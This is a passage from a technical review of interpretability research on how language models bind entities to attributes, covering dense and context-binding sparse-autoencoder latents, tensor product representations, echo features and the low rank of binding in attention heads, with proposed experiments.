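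The pairs arise because latent activations can't be negative. Suppose a quantity varies along a direction $v$ and has the values −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 on five tokens. A latent with direction $v$ can represent 1 and 3 but not −1 and −3, so a second latent with direction $-v$ represents those. At most one of the two is active on any token.

A single latent could also represent the same values if the SAE's constant term were $-3v$, but it would need the activations 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 15. A penalty on the size of activations would therefore favor the pair.

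*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out the general solution for a quantity that varies along one line. When the penalty is small, the best constant term is the median of the values, because the median minimises the sum of distances to all of them. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution is two latents with opposite directions. A small cluster of very high values does not need its own latent. In simulations, the switch from one latent to two came at the predicted point.

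The proof assumes a penalty on the size of activations, whereas JumpReLU and TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents. A pair still has an advantage in these SAEs because both of its latents can stay off when the quantity is near the middle of its range, which may be the case for many tokens.

In the ideal solution, no latent is active on more than half of the tokens, but real SAEs are sometimes far from this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) covers five common designs. The densest latent in a typical SAE was active on at least 99% of inputs for four of them, but on only about 60% for TopK. Such dense latents are usually rare. The median share of latents active on more than 90% of inputs was 0.02 to 0.04%, which would be three to seven in a dictionary of 16,384. The highest share was 10%, in a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model.

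If the pairs come from the ban on negative activations, an SAE without the ban should need only one latent per line. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes such an SAE. It keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can represent both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows on artificial data that a signed dictionary needs half as many entries as a non-negative one. But in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK on both a small Pythia model and a vision model. Together, the results suggest that the line is a property of the model's activations, which a non-negative SAE splits into two latents.

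### Stable subspace, unstable latents

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. We would expect this if training barely favours one set of axes over another. Suppose that two quantities are present on almost every token, one along $v_1$ and the other along $v_2$. An SAE can reconstruct them with latents along $v_1$ and $v_2$, or along any two other independent directions in the same plane. Either way it needs about two active latents per token, so limiting the number of active latents doesn't favour the true axes. The choice matters more for rare quantities, because the wrong axes would require two latents on tokens where one should be enough.

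Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dense latent may mix several quantities, or may be a noisy sum of rare features rather than a single dense feature. Interpreting an individual latent can then be confusing, even if the subspace as a whole has a clear role.

A stronger version of the problem appears in Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of many models, a few activations are so large that 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan show that a TopK SAE has infinitely many ways to rebuild this direction exactly. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The SAE could use a latent along $v$, or it could use two slanted ones,

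$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

which add up to $v$ because the parts along $u$ cancel. TopK counts active latents but not their size, so as long as it has latents to spare, it has no reason to choose the straight one.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal harmed the model most had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Much of the harm came from breaking the cancellation between $d_+$ and $d_-$. Removing $d_+$ but not $d_-$ adds an error along $u$ to the reconstruction, and this error does not come from the model. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of activations, the share of the top 50 that recurred in other runs rose from 6% to 95%.

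The finding is a reason to be cautious about interpreting individual latents, but it is weaker evidence against context-binding latents because Gemma-2-2b was one of the three models, out of ten, that did not have the problem. Its dominant direction holds 78% of the variance, and 87% of its 50 most important latents recurred in other runs. Delisle and Tan took their activations from layer 13, which is in the range where Sun and colleagues found context-binding latents. However, they ranked latents by importance and did not test whether context-binding latents recur. Training several SAEs on layers 12 to 17 and looking for the same pairs would answer this.

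### Latents whose subject changes with the text

Sun and colleagues classified dense latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma-2-2b. Besides context-binding latents, they found dense latents that track a token's position in the text, regulate how certain the model's prediction is, promote next words that start with a particular letter, mark content words such as nouns and verbs, or reconstruct the first principal component. All these classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

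Context-binding latents stood out because they stay active over long unbroken stretches of text. A latent with a density of 0.3 that switched on and off at random would stay on for an average of $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.4, tokens at a time. Sun and colleagues divided each latent's actual average run length by the average expected at random for its density, so a high value means that the latent stays on for longer than chance would predict. They excluded latents that only follow position in the text.

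Within a stretch of text, the active latent seemed to track a specific subject, and when the text moved on, the opposite latent in the pair often became active instead. In one text, a latent from layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference. The table shows this pair and two others. Its last two columns give the share of unclear verdicts in a steering test described below.

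| Layer and pair | Subjects in one text | Subjects in another text | Unclear, examples from the same text | Unclear, examples from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: 7541 / 2009 | casino facts / looking for a buyer | healthcare / press conference | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| 12: 14906 / 14599 | descriptions of a game / teams, winning and losing | sunrise / years or locations | 5.1% | 71.7% |
| 13: 15275 / 11449 | children's mental health / a podcast | a restaurant chain's promotions / financial measures | 2.9% | 70.4% |

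These descriptions are interpretations of where the latents were active, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits a few highlighted passages. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether steering the model along these directions changes what it writes.

### Steering the model towards one subject

The test used web texts of at least 400 tokens that ended at a line break, and applied these steps to each pair of latents.

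1. Collect the phrases of five or more tokens in the text on which each latent was active.
2. Let Gemma-2-2b continue the text. Ask another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the continuation is more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether this is unclear.
3. Let the model continue the text again while steering it towards the first latent, and once more while steering it towards the second. Ask for a verdict each time.

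To steer towards the first latent, Sun and colleagues changed the activation $x$ at the last token each time the model produced a new one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - P\,x + 2a_1 d_1$$

Here $P$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the two latents' directions, $d_1$ is the first latent's direction, and $a_1$ is that latent's activation earlier in the same text. Removing $Px$ first keeps the old value on this line from canceling the new one.

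A continuation may resemble the first latent's phrases even without steering, so the raw verdicts would overstate the effect. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only flips, the cases in which steering changed the verdict, and measured the share that went in the intended direction. They classed a pair as context-binding if that share exceeded 75%. The pair from layer 13 in the table reached 81.5%, and the second pair from layer 12 reached 76.5%.

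If steering only made the model's output more random, about half of the flips between the two latents would go the right way. Sun and colleagues considered pairs with at least 40 flips. With 40 independent flips, a score of 75% is about three standard deviations above chance, so luck probably doesn't explain all the pairs that passed. However, the paper compares dense latents only with each other and reports no steering along random directions or with ordinary rare latents.

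Sun and colleagues then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge's verdict was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases with phrases from the same text and 53 to 80% with phrases from other texts. If a latent had a fixed and obvious meaning, such as a famous bridge, the judge could still have matched phrases from other texts to the continuation.

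The low figures are less informative because the continuation of a text about a casino will probably resemble some earlier passage regardless of the steering. The correct flips are better evidence that the directions matter, since they depend on which passage the continuation resembles.

### A hidden general meaning

Adding the same direction led the model to different subjects in different texts, so the subject must have come from the text. The direction might be a label that the model had attached to the passage about the casino, in which case adding it at the last token would make the model look up whatever carries the same label. Or it might have a general meaning that is hard to name, such as "background information" as opposed to "something that is happening". Steering towards background information would bring up the casino's history in one text and healthcare in another, without any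 label.

The two texts for the first pair in the table fit the second explanation fairly well, since looking for a buyer and holding a press conference are both events. Two examples are too few to establish that explanation, but they show how a general property could be mistaken for a subject that changes with the text.

Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from five phrases at a time. When the phrases came from one text, the explanations were specific, such as a series of novels, a rock band or the effects of trauma on children. When they came from different texts, the explanations were vague. Four of the ten vague explanations printed in the paper describe references to a specific, named or identifiable thing. This might be the latent's general meaning, or just what a language model writes when given five unrelated phrases. Sun and colleagues expected some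 loss of detail for any latent, because explanations based on one text tend to overfit it. They say they can't rule out an abstract property that no one has been able to interpret.

With phrases from other texts, 20 to 47% of the verdicts were still clear. If those verdicts agreed with the direction of steering more often than chance, the phrases from different texts must have shared something the judge could recognise, which would support the general explanation. The paper gives only the share of unclear verdicts, not how often the clear ones agreed with the steering.

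### From topics to entities and attributes

Even if the directions are labels, they label the topic, and binding needs labels that distinguish entities within a topic. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", the topic is the same throughout, but the two countries need different labels. In the lists of 20 groups that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, a latent that stays active for a whole passage would be equally active on every group, so it would not help the model find what Tim loves.

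The sign of the activation along a single line can also distinguish only two things, so tracking three people in a text would take several pairs of latents or different activation strengths along one line. Sun and colleagues mention the binding-ID work as a possible parallel but say their findings do not directly prove a binding mechanism. Their evidence about what the latents mean comes from one model with 2 billion parameters and one SAE per layer, and no one appears to have published a replication of the steering result.

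An experiment could connect the two lines of research by asking whether the label that binds a country to a person lies in the dense subspace. Gemma-2-2b would be a good place to start, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that items in a list carry information about their order and their group's words in layers 12 to 19, which include the layers with context-binding latents. Researchers would first estimate the difference vector $\Delta_A(1)$, the average change in a country's activation from the first pair to the second, and check that exchanging labels with it reverses the model's answers. They would then split it into two parts,

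$$\Delta_A(1) = P_D\,\Delta_A(1) + (I - P_D)\,\Delta_A(1)$$

where $P_D$ projects onto the directions of the dense latents in that layer and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first part goes to "France" and is subtracted from "Thailand", and a separate run does the same with the second part.

If the dense directions hold the label, the first part alone should make the model answer that Alice lives in Thailand, and the second should change little. A random subspace of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the number of directions. Exchanging the people's labels as well should restore the original answers, as it did in LLaMA-30b. If only the second part reverses the answers, binding labels and dense latents are separate, at least for texts of this kind. Repeating the test with only the context-binding pairs in $P_D$ would show whether the effect comes from those latents or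 from other dense ones.

The texts should also vary topic and person independently, so that some have two people and one topic, and others have one person and two topics. A latent that follows the topic should switch only in the second kind of text, and a latent that labels the person should switch only in the first.

A further test would be to steer with the direction while blocking attention from the last token to the passages marked with it. If the direction is a label that the model looks up, the block should remove most of the steering effect. If the direction has a general meaning, steering should still push the continuation towards, say, events or background, even though the model could no longer take details from those passages.

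## Whether a sparse dictionary can represent a binding

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is fixed after training, which makes binding awkward to represent because a word's label can change from text to text. "France" may belong to the first person in one text and to the second in another. The dictionary therefore has to represent both the word and its label, either with a separate latent for each combination or with one set of latents for words and another for labels.

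### One latent per pair or separate latents

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 words and a model uses 10 binding labels. A dictionary with one latent per combination, such as "France with label 0", needs 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 latents. A dictionary with separate latents for words and labels needs only 50,010, and it represents "France with label 0" by activating the latent for "France" and the latent for label 0.

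A dictionary with a latent for each pairing of word and label is larger than one with separate label latents, but its latents are active less often. The latent for "France with label 0" is active only when France has that label, whereas a label latent is active on every item with that label. If a fifth of the tokens in a text carry labels and the text has two entity groups, each label latent is active on about 10% of tokens, the threshold for a dense latent. Unlike a context-binding latent, a label latent would switch on and off as the text moves between entities within a single topic.

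SAE training tends to favour pair latents. Suppose the vectors for the word and the label are perpendicular and both have length 1. Two separate latents can rebuild their sum with activations that add up to 2. A single pair latent pointing along the sum can rebuild it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The pair latent therefore incurs a smaller penalty, whether the penalty applies to the number of active latents or to the size of their activations. But an SAE with 16,384 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 500,000 pairs, so it would probably learn pair latents only for the most common combinations and represent the rest less precisely.

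Real dictionaries contain similar splits. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an SAE that had separate latents for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions. These latents combine a kind of word with a topic rather than a binding label, but the effect on the dictionary is the same.

Separate latents for people and verbs can also be ambiguous when one token holds two bindings. In the sentences about what Alice and Bob prepare and consume, "food" and "drinks" would activate the same four latents, two for the people and two for the verbs. Pair latents such as "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" distinguish the two objects, but 10,000 names and 5,000 verbs would need 50 million of them. Pairing each word with its clause, as in "Alice in the first clause", takes only 15,000 × 2 = 30,000 latents for two clauses,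 and the two objects still activate different sets.

### Deriving pair latents from a tensor product

In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy showed that SAE latents of the pair type follow from a tensor product representation. They start from their encoder, $h = W\operatorname{vec}(E) + b$, where $E$ is that representation and $b$ is a constant. Deriving a latent for "linguist as subject" then takes three steps.

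1. Undo the compression. With $W^+$ the pseudoinverse of $W$, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has, $W^+(h-b)$ gives an estimate of $E$.
2. Multiply the estimate by the unbinding vector $u_j$ for the subject role, which returns the vector of whatever word is the subject.
3. Take the dot product of that vector with $f_\star$, the vector for "linguist".

Each step is linear, so all three combine into one set of encoder weights $d$ and one constant $c$:

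$$d = (W^+)^\top (u_j \otimes f_\star), \qquad c = -d^\top b, \qquad \text{latent} = \operatorname{ReLU}(d^\top h + c)$$

Zhang and McCoy constructed one latent for each filler-role pair in their subject-verb-object sentences, using a ReLU to set negative values to zero. The 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs gave 159 latents. They used the pseudoinverse of the encoder weights as the decoder, so they did not need to train an SAE.

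They compared these constructed SAEs with TopK SAEs they trained on the same activations, which came from three sentence-embedding models and from three language models at the final period. Besides $R^2$, they measured feature quality, the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't, where 50% is chance. They first matched each trained latent with its best-fitting pair.

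| Model | $R^2$ of the tensor product encoder | $R^2$, trained SAE | $R^2$, constructed SAE | Quality, trained SAE | Quality, constructed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 73% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 81% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 94% | 95% |
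| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 98% | 99.9% |

In Qwen3-8B, the encoder explains 71% of the variance but the SAE built from it explains 99%. The encoder predicts the activation from the three words alone, treating each pair as present or absent, while the SAE receives the real activation and can give each latent any strength. The three words determine each sentence, so whatever the encoder misses must come from interactions between the words or from imperfect fitting. For example, the contribution of "linguist as subject" might depend on the verb. The high $R^2$ of the constructed SAE shows that 159 directions cover nearly all the variation, but not that the activation is a sum of three pair vectors. In the language models, 26 to 36% of the variance doesn't fit such a sum.

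The quality measure also can't separate the two kinds of dictionary. Take a latent that is active whenever "actor" appears, as subject or as object. It would be equally active on all sentences with "actor" as the subject and on 1 in 77 of the others. Its quality for "actor as subject" would therefore be

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{77} \approx 99.4\%$$

This is higher than the average for any of the trained SAEs, although the latent ignores the role altogether.

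The construction also doesn't keep the number of active latents small. Suppose the vectors for "doctor", "nurse" and "chef" were (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The latent for "doctor as subject" would be 1 when the subject is a doctor, 0.6 when it is a nurse and 0 when it is a chef. It could still have high quality, which requires only that the doctor sentences score highest. The trained SAEs were not very sparse, given that only three words vary in each sentence. In the search for good settings, the language-model SAEs with the best quality had 64 or 128 active latents per token, and the embedding-model SAEs had 8 or 32.

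The fixed sentence pattern limits the conclusions further. The period comes after the subject, the verb and the object, so it has to hold three bindings at once. Separate latents for words and roles could not distinguish "the doctor will see the lawyer" from "the lawyer will see the doctor". Representing pairs also took few extra latents, since there were only 159 pairs, compared with 82 words and three roles. Ordinary text has far more words and roles, and the roles vary from sentence to sentence. Zhang and McCoy chose the fixed pattern to know in advance which features to expect, and they leave more variable structures to future work.

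### Evidence that pairs share their parts

A dictionary with one latent per pair lists "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" as unrelated entries, even if the model relates them. Researchers can test whether the model does by leaving some pairs out of an encoder's training. If every pair had its own arbitrary vector, an encoder trained without "linguist as object" would have no basis for predicting that pair's vector.

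Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position, then trained encoders on the embedding models. The encoders did nearly as well on sentences with at least one withheld noun-position pair (average $R^2$ of 0.95) as on other unseen sentences (0.97).

In a companion paper from the same month, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used tensor product encoders to approximate activations in small networks and seven language models. They also tested the encoders on withheld filler-role pairs and compared the results with guessing the arrangement from the words present. For three words in positions where the encoder never saw them, such a guess would be right one time in 3! = 6. The encoders clearly beat this baseline on activations at periods in all seven language models, and on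 all but arithmetic among six tasks given to GPT-OSS-20B. As a check, the researchers built networks with no systematic way of combining fillers and roles, and the encoders failed on withheld pairs in those networks.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models bind fillers to roles systematically, perhaps in addition to storing some pairs as single units. A pair dictionary can describe such activations, but it has to learn 500,000 directions separately, although a much smaller set of word and role vectors would generate them.

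They also tested whether their encoders preserve the information that GPT-OSS needs to answer. They replaced the model's activations for the input with the encoders' approximations, at every token and layer except where the wording was the same in every prompt. One task gives the model two Python functions and two lists, stored in variables x and y, and asks for the output of a call such as "alter(x)", so the model has to bind each variable to its list. With the best choice of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on all six tasks.

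In that best version, each token holds a pair for itself and one for every earlier token. A version in which each token holds only its own pair worked less well. So if the description is right, the twentieth token holds 20 pairs, and an SAE with one latent per pair would have to activate 20 latents there and more at each later token. This may overstate what the model stores, since, as McCoy and colleagues point out, a good approximation can contain information that the model doesn't have.

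The same encoders were also used to edit bindings. To move an adjective from the object to the subject, for instance, the edit subtracted the vector for "clever" as an object adjective and added the one for "clever" as a subject adjective. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the answer that matched the edited input 90% of the time. In the Python task, it did so for 95% of edits that moved a letter from one list to the other and 96% of those that changed which variable the function received.

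Changing the activations at a word's own token was almost enough to replace the word, but it worked much less well for changing a role, because information about structure was also spread over other tokens. An SAE describes one token at a time, so its latents at a single token would show only part of such a binding.

These experiments show that the activations contain a structure of fillers and roles, but they don't show that SAE training would find it. The researchers chose the fillers and roles for each task by hand, and the best roles were specific to the task.

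### Labels that vary continuously

Both types of dictionary assume a finite list of labels. But in LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt found that points between and beyond the model's own labels also worked as labels, as long as the two labels in a text were far enough apart. If only distance matters, the labels need not fall into groups that recur from text to text. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that they could then be effectively random in each text, and there might be no recurring pattern for dictionary learning to find.

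Later evidence makes fully random labels unlikely. Feng and Steinhardt averaged their difference vectors over 500 texts, and the averages would have been close to zero if the labels for the first and second pairs had been random in every text. Dai and colleagues also found that activations line up by order of mention across texts. An SAE could therefore learn latents for "first" and "second", though these may be less distinct in long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the activations of neighbouring groups overlap.

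The interpolation experiment is also weaker evidence against a finite list than it first appears, because Feng and Steinhardt created the intermediate labels themselves. The experiment shows that the model can use these labels, not that it normally produces them. A dictionary needs to describe only the labels the model produces on ordinary text.

A broader challenge is that some features may need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels et al. (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A day at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. These depend on each other and don't occur separately, so treating each as its own feature would misdescribe the circle. The binding plane in LLaMA-13b may be similar, since the distance between two points matters there, not their position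 along any particular axis. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that Engels et al.'s work also shows how a network could learn something like slots, by placing several multi-dimensional features in one activation and keeping them apart with linear transformations.

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can reply that many narrow latents can tile a continuous variable. On a circle, each latent would cover a short arc. If a point lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent's direction, that latent can supply $\cos\varphi$ of it, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. With $N$ evenly spaced latents and a circle of radius 1, the average error is

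$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{4\pi/N}$$

The table compares this with four latents that point along the two axes, one for each positive and negative direction.

| Latents | Active on each point | Share of the circle on which each latent is active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 along the axes | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 narrow | 1 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 16 narrow | 1 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 32 narrow | 1 | 3.1% | 0.3% |

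Sixteen narrow latents describe the circle quite well, and each is active on a small part of it. The axis latents describe it exactly but are dense. So a dictionary can represent a continuous variable with sparse latents, but it needs more of them and loses some accuracy.

A dictionary needs at least $2^d$ latents to keep every direction in a $d$-dimensional space within 30 degrees of some latent. This is about 1,000 latents for 10 dimensions and more than $10^{15}$ for 50, the number of directions that Feng and colleagues kept for the binding subspace in Tulu-2-13b. These are worst-case figures for labels that could point in any direction. If the labels always fall near the same ten directions, ten latents are enough.

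Tiling also depends on the shape of the path that the labels follow. Along a straight line, a latent with a fixed threshold is active on everything past some point, so if the labels for "first", "second" and "third" lay exactly on a line, no such latent could mark only "second". In LLaMA-13b the three labels formed a triangle, so each corner could have its own latent. For longer lists the index rises steadily along one main direction, and tiling would work only if the activations also curve away from it. TopK SAEs are less restricted because their latents compete. If latent $i$ has the score $2c_i x - c_i^2$ at point $x$, the latent whose centre $c_i$ is closest to $x$ scores highest.

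Tiling a variable also makes its structure harder to see. The list of 16 latents doesn't show that latent 5 is next to latent 6, although the model seems to match labels by distance. Researchers can recover the arrangement by grouping latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did with SAE latents to find the circles.

### How binding can mislead dictionary learning

Even when a dictionary reconstructs a binding accurately, its latents can give a misleading picture of what the model represents. Wattenberg and Viégas give an idealised example. Suppose a network has $m$ features with directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, each present on a random $1/m$ of tokens. The network records an ordered pair as $z = x + Ay$, the same kind of sum as in their toxicity example, but with a random matrix $A$. The directions $Av_i$ are then nearly perpendicular to the original $v_i$, so $z$ resembles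 a sparse sum of $2m$ unrelated features, and the dictionary will probably contain both $v_i$ and $Av_i$ for every concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each feature.

The 77 subject latents and 77 object latents that Zhang and McCoy constructed are echoes in this sense. "Linguist" has one of each, and the dictionary doesn't indicate that both concern the same word, so a reader might count two concepts where the model has one concept in two roles.

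With outer products the number of latents grows much faster. If $x$ and $y$ are sparse sums of the $m$ features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, and a linear map $\pi$ compresses their outer product, the activation is

$$\pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

Every combination of $i$ and $j$ now has its own direction, which gives $m^2$ possible features. For 10,000 concepts, that is 100 million.

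Many of those combinations would be too rare to learn. If "inspiring" and "architecture", an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, each occur independently on one token in a thousand, the pair occurs on one token in a million. An SAE then has a thousand times fewer examples of the pair to learn from than of either feature alone. Rare pairs may therefore be missing from the dictionary even though the model represents them in the same way as common ones. Wattenberg and Viégas call such features "dark matter". This is a serious problem for binding, because the pairings that matter in a text are often new.

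They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many latents to their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echoes and would let researchers sort the dictionary by concept and role. The tensor product account predicts that such a transformation exists. In the formula for the encoder weights, $d$ depends on the word only through $f_\star$, so changing the role from subject to object changes the weights of every noun in the same way. The two slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B were far from rotated copies of each other, but a linear transformation other than a rotation could still relate them.

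Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They propose training dictionaries on synthetic data in which the experimenter knows how the items are combined, to measure how often echoes and missing pairs arise in practice.

### Putting reconstructions back into the model

A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that an SAE preserves bindings. If the label accounts for 2% of the variance in an activation, an SAE with an $R^2$ of 0.97 could lose the label completely. A more direct test is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and check whether the model still pairs the right items. Zhang and McCoy did not run this test on their SAEs. The replacement experiments by McCoy and colleagues come closest, but they used tensor product encoders with hand-picked roles.

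Researchers could test SAEs on the texts about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. They could replace the activations at the names and countries with SAE reconstructions, keep the later tokens' activations at their original values as Feng and Steinhardt did, and ask the model where each person lives. If the model started choosing between Paris and Bangkok at random, the reconstructions would have kept the countries but lost the labels. If it named other cities, the reconstructions would have lost the countries. Researchers could then repeat the replacement, restoring only the labels' directions from the original activations, to see whether the missing labels caused the errors.

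Researchers could test which type of dictionary the SAE has learned by putting the same country in the first group and then in the second, and recording which latents change. The same few latents should change for every country if the SAE has separate label latents, while a different set should change for each country if it has pair latents. Fifty countries in two groups would need about 52 latents with separate labels and 100 with pairs. The SAE might also have pair latents for France and Japan but not for less common countries. Its reconstructions should then preserve the bindings of common countries better than those of rare ones, a difference that an average over all countries would hide.

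## Whether the computation of binding can be sparse

An SAE describes a single token's activation. To answer a question, a model also has to compare two tokens, because an attention head must find the earlier token whose label, word or pointer matches the question. Even if a few latents could represent every label, the comparison might still depend on many directions and weights.

### Matching as a product of two vectors

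Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at the last token and $x_s$ the one at an earlier token such as "Thailand". Without the rotation and scaling, the head's score for this pair is

$$\ell_{ts} = x_t^\top\, \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_q^\top W_k$$

The matrix $\Omega$ is the head's query-key matrix. In Llama 3.1-8B it has about 17 million entries, but its rank is at most 128, the length of the query vectors. The score therefore depends on at most 128 directions at each token, and binding may need far fewer. The matrix $H$ that Feng and colleagues estimated for binding labels has the same form, but it describes the whole model's answers instead of one head's score.

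Suppose a head could use only one direction. Each score would be the product of one number from the query and one from the key. If the key's number is the item's ordinal index $k$, the score is $ak$, where $a$ comes from the query. The last item scores highest when $a$ is positive and the first scores highest when $a$ is negative, so no value of $a$ can select an item in between. Numbering the items differently would not help, because the highest score always goes to the item with the largest or smallest number.

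Two directions are enough to select any item. The following example is a constructed illustration, not a finding about real models. Let the key of item $k$ be $(k, k^2)$ and let the query for item $q$ be $b\,(2q, -1)$, where $b$ sets the strength of the match. The score is then

$$b\,(2qk - k^2) = b\,q^2 - b\,(k-q)^2$$

The term $bq^2$ is the same for every item, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the attention weights

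$$a_k = \frac{e^{-b(k-q)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-b(j-q)^2}}$$

This is a discretised Gaussian, centred on the target and defined only at whole numbers. It works because the keys lie on a curve. An item can score higher than all the others for some query only if its key is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the keys. Every point on a parabola or circle is such a corner, but on a straight line only the two ends are.

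In a long list with $b = 1$, a target in the middle gets about 56% of the attention and each of its neighbours gets 21%. A target at either end gets about 72%, because it has only one neighbour. At $b = 3$ the target's share rises to 91% in the middle and 95% at the ends. The number of directions doesn't limit the precision here, but in a real network noise in the labels and limits on the size of the vectors would.

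The measured blur looks similar to the blur in the example, but its width varies more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by order accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers when the target was in the middle of a list and nearly all of them when it was at either end. In the example, an end target can never get more than twice the attention weight of a middle one. If $b$ were low enough to give a middle target 20% of the attention, an end target would get only 33%. Shares of answers and attention weights are different quantities, so this comparison is only approximate.

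A variable width doesn't require more directions. The query could be stronger for targets near the ends, or the labels in the middle could be closer together, as their measured overlap suggests. If the middle labels were 0.35 apart instead of 1, a target there would get about 20% at $b = 1$.

### Few directions, few active parts or few weights

Both directions in the example are active on every item, so the comparison has low rank but is not sparse. Suppose instead that a list of 20 items has one part for each place, so that only the seventh part is active on the seventh item. The head then needs a weight for each pair of a query place and a key place, or 400 weights in total. Setting these weights to the quadratic scores at $b = 1$ makes 390 of them nonzero.

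The head could also keep weights only for places at most two apart, scoring the target 9, its neighbours 8, items two places away 5 and all others 0. This takes 94 weights. All three designs give a middle target 56% of the attention.

| Design for a list of 20 | Parts active on each item | Nonzero weights | Rank of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions, $k$ and $k^2$ | 2 of 2 | 2 | 2 |
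| One part per place, same scores | 1 of 20 | 390 | 2 |
| One part per place, nearby places only | 1 of 20 | 94 | at least 18 |

The third design has fewer weights than the second but a much higher rank. The first has the lowest rank, and it has the fewest weights only because the example uses the two directions as its axes. A rank-two matrix can have millions of nonzero entries in the coordinates of the residual stream.

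### The rank of binding in real heads

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* estimates how many directions binding uses in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each prompt puts nine objects in lettered boxes and asks which box holds one of them. In Llama, the researchers selected nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. For each head they averaged the product of query and key over matching pairs and subtracted the average over pairs that don't match:

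$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

To isolate order, they compared the box whose position matches the queried object's with boxes in other positions. To isolate the word, they compared the box that holds the jam with the same box in a copy of the text where it holds a pen. They then counted how many singular values of $\Delta C$ are needed to account for 99% of its squared Frobenius norm.

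The order signal usually had rank 2 or 3, and the word signal had rank 9 or 10. Both ranks levelled off as the researchers added objects. If each of nine places had its own direction, the order signal would have rank 8, so the heads apparently represent these places along a few shared directions. Similarly, a head that uses ten directions for all words can't have a separate direction for each of thousands of words.

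The rank excludes any direction in which the query stays the same for all targets. In the quadratic example it would be 1, because the query's second number is $-b$ whatever the target. A rank of 2 or 3 therefore suggests that the query itself follows a curve as the target changes, as it would if the places lay on an arc. The measured rank can also be wrong when a head's features together need more dimensions than the head has. In small trained heads whose true ranks the researchers knew, the method recovered those ranks only when the features fit.

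Further tests showed that the heads use these directions. Swapping the order components of the keys at the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the word components had a similar effect, and swapping both moved most of the attention. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. Part of the score lay outside both subspaces, and the researchers did not look for a subspace that holds the pointers of the reflexive mechanism.

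This is good evidence that binding has a low-rank form in ordinary language models, at least in heads selected for attending to the right box. It doesn't support a sparse form, because if each word is a different mixture of the same ten directions, every comparison will use most of them.

### Few terms in each comparison

A head could also have high rank overall and still use only a few directions for any one pair of tokens. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this with the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix. It splits each score into a sum of terms, each of which multiplies one direction at the querying token by one direction at the other:

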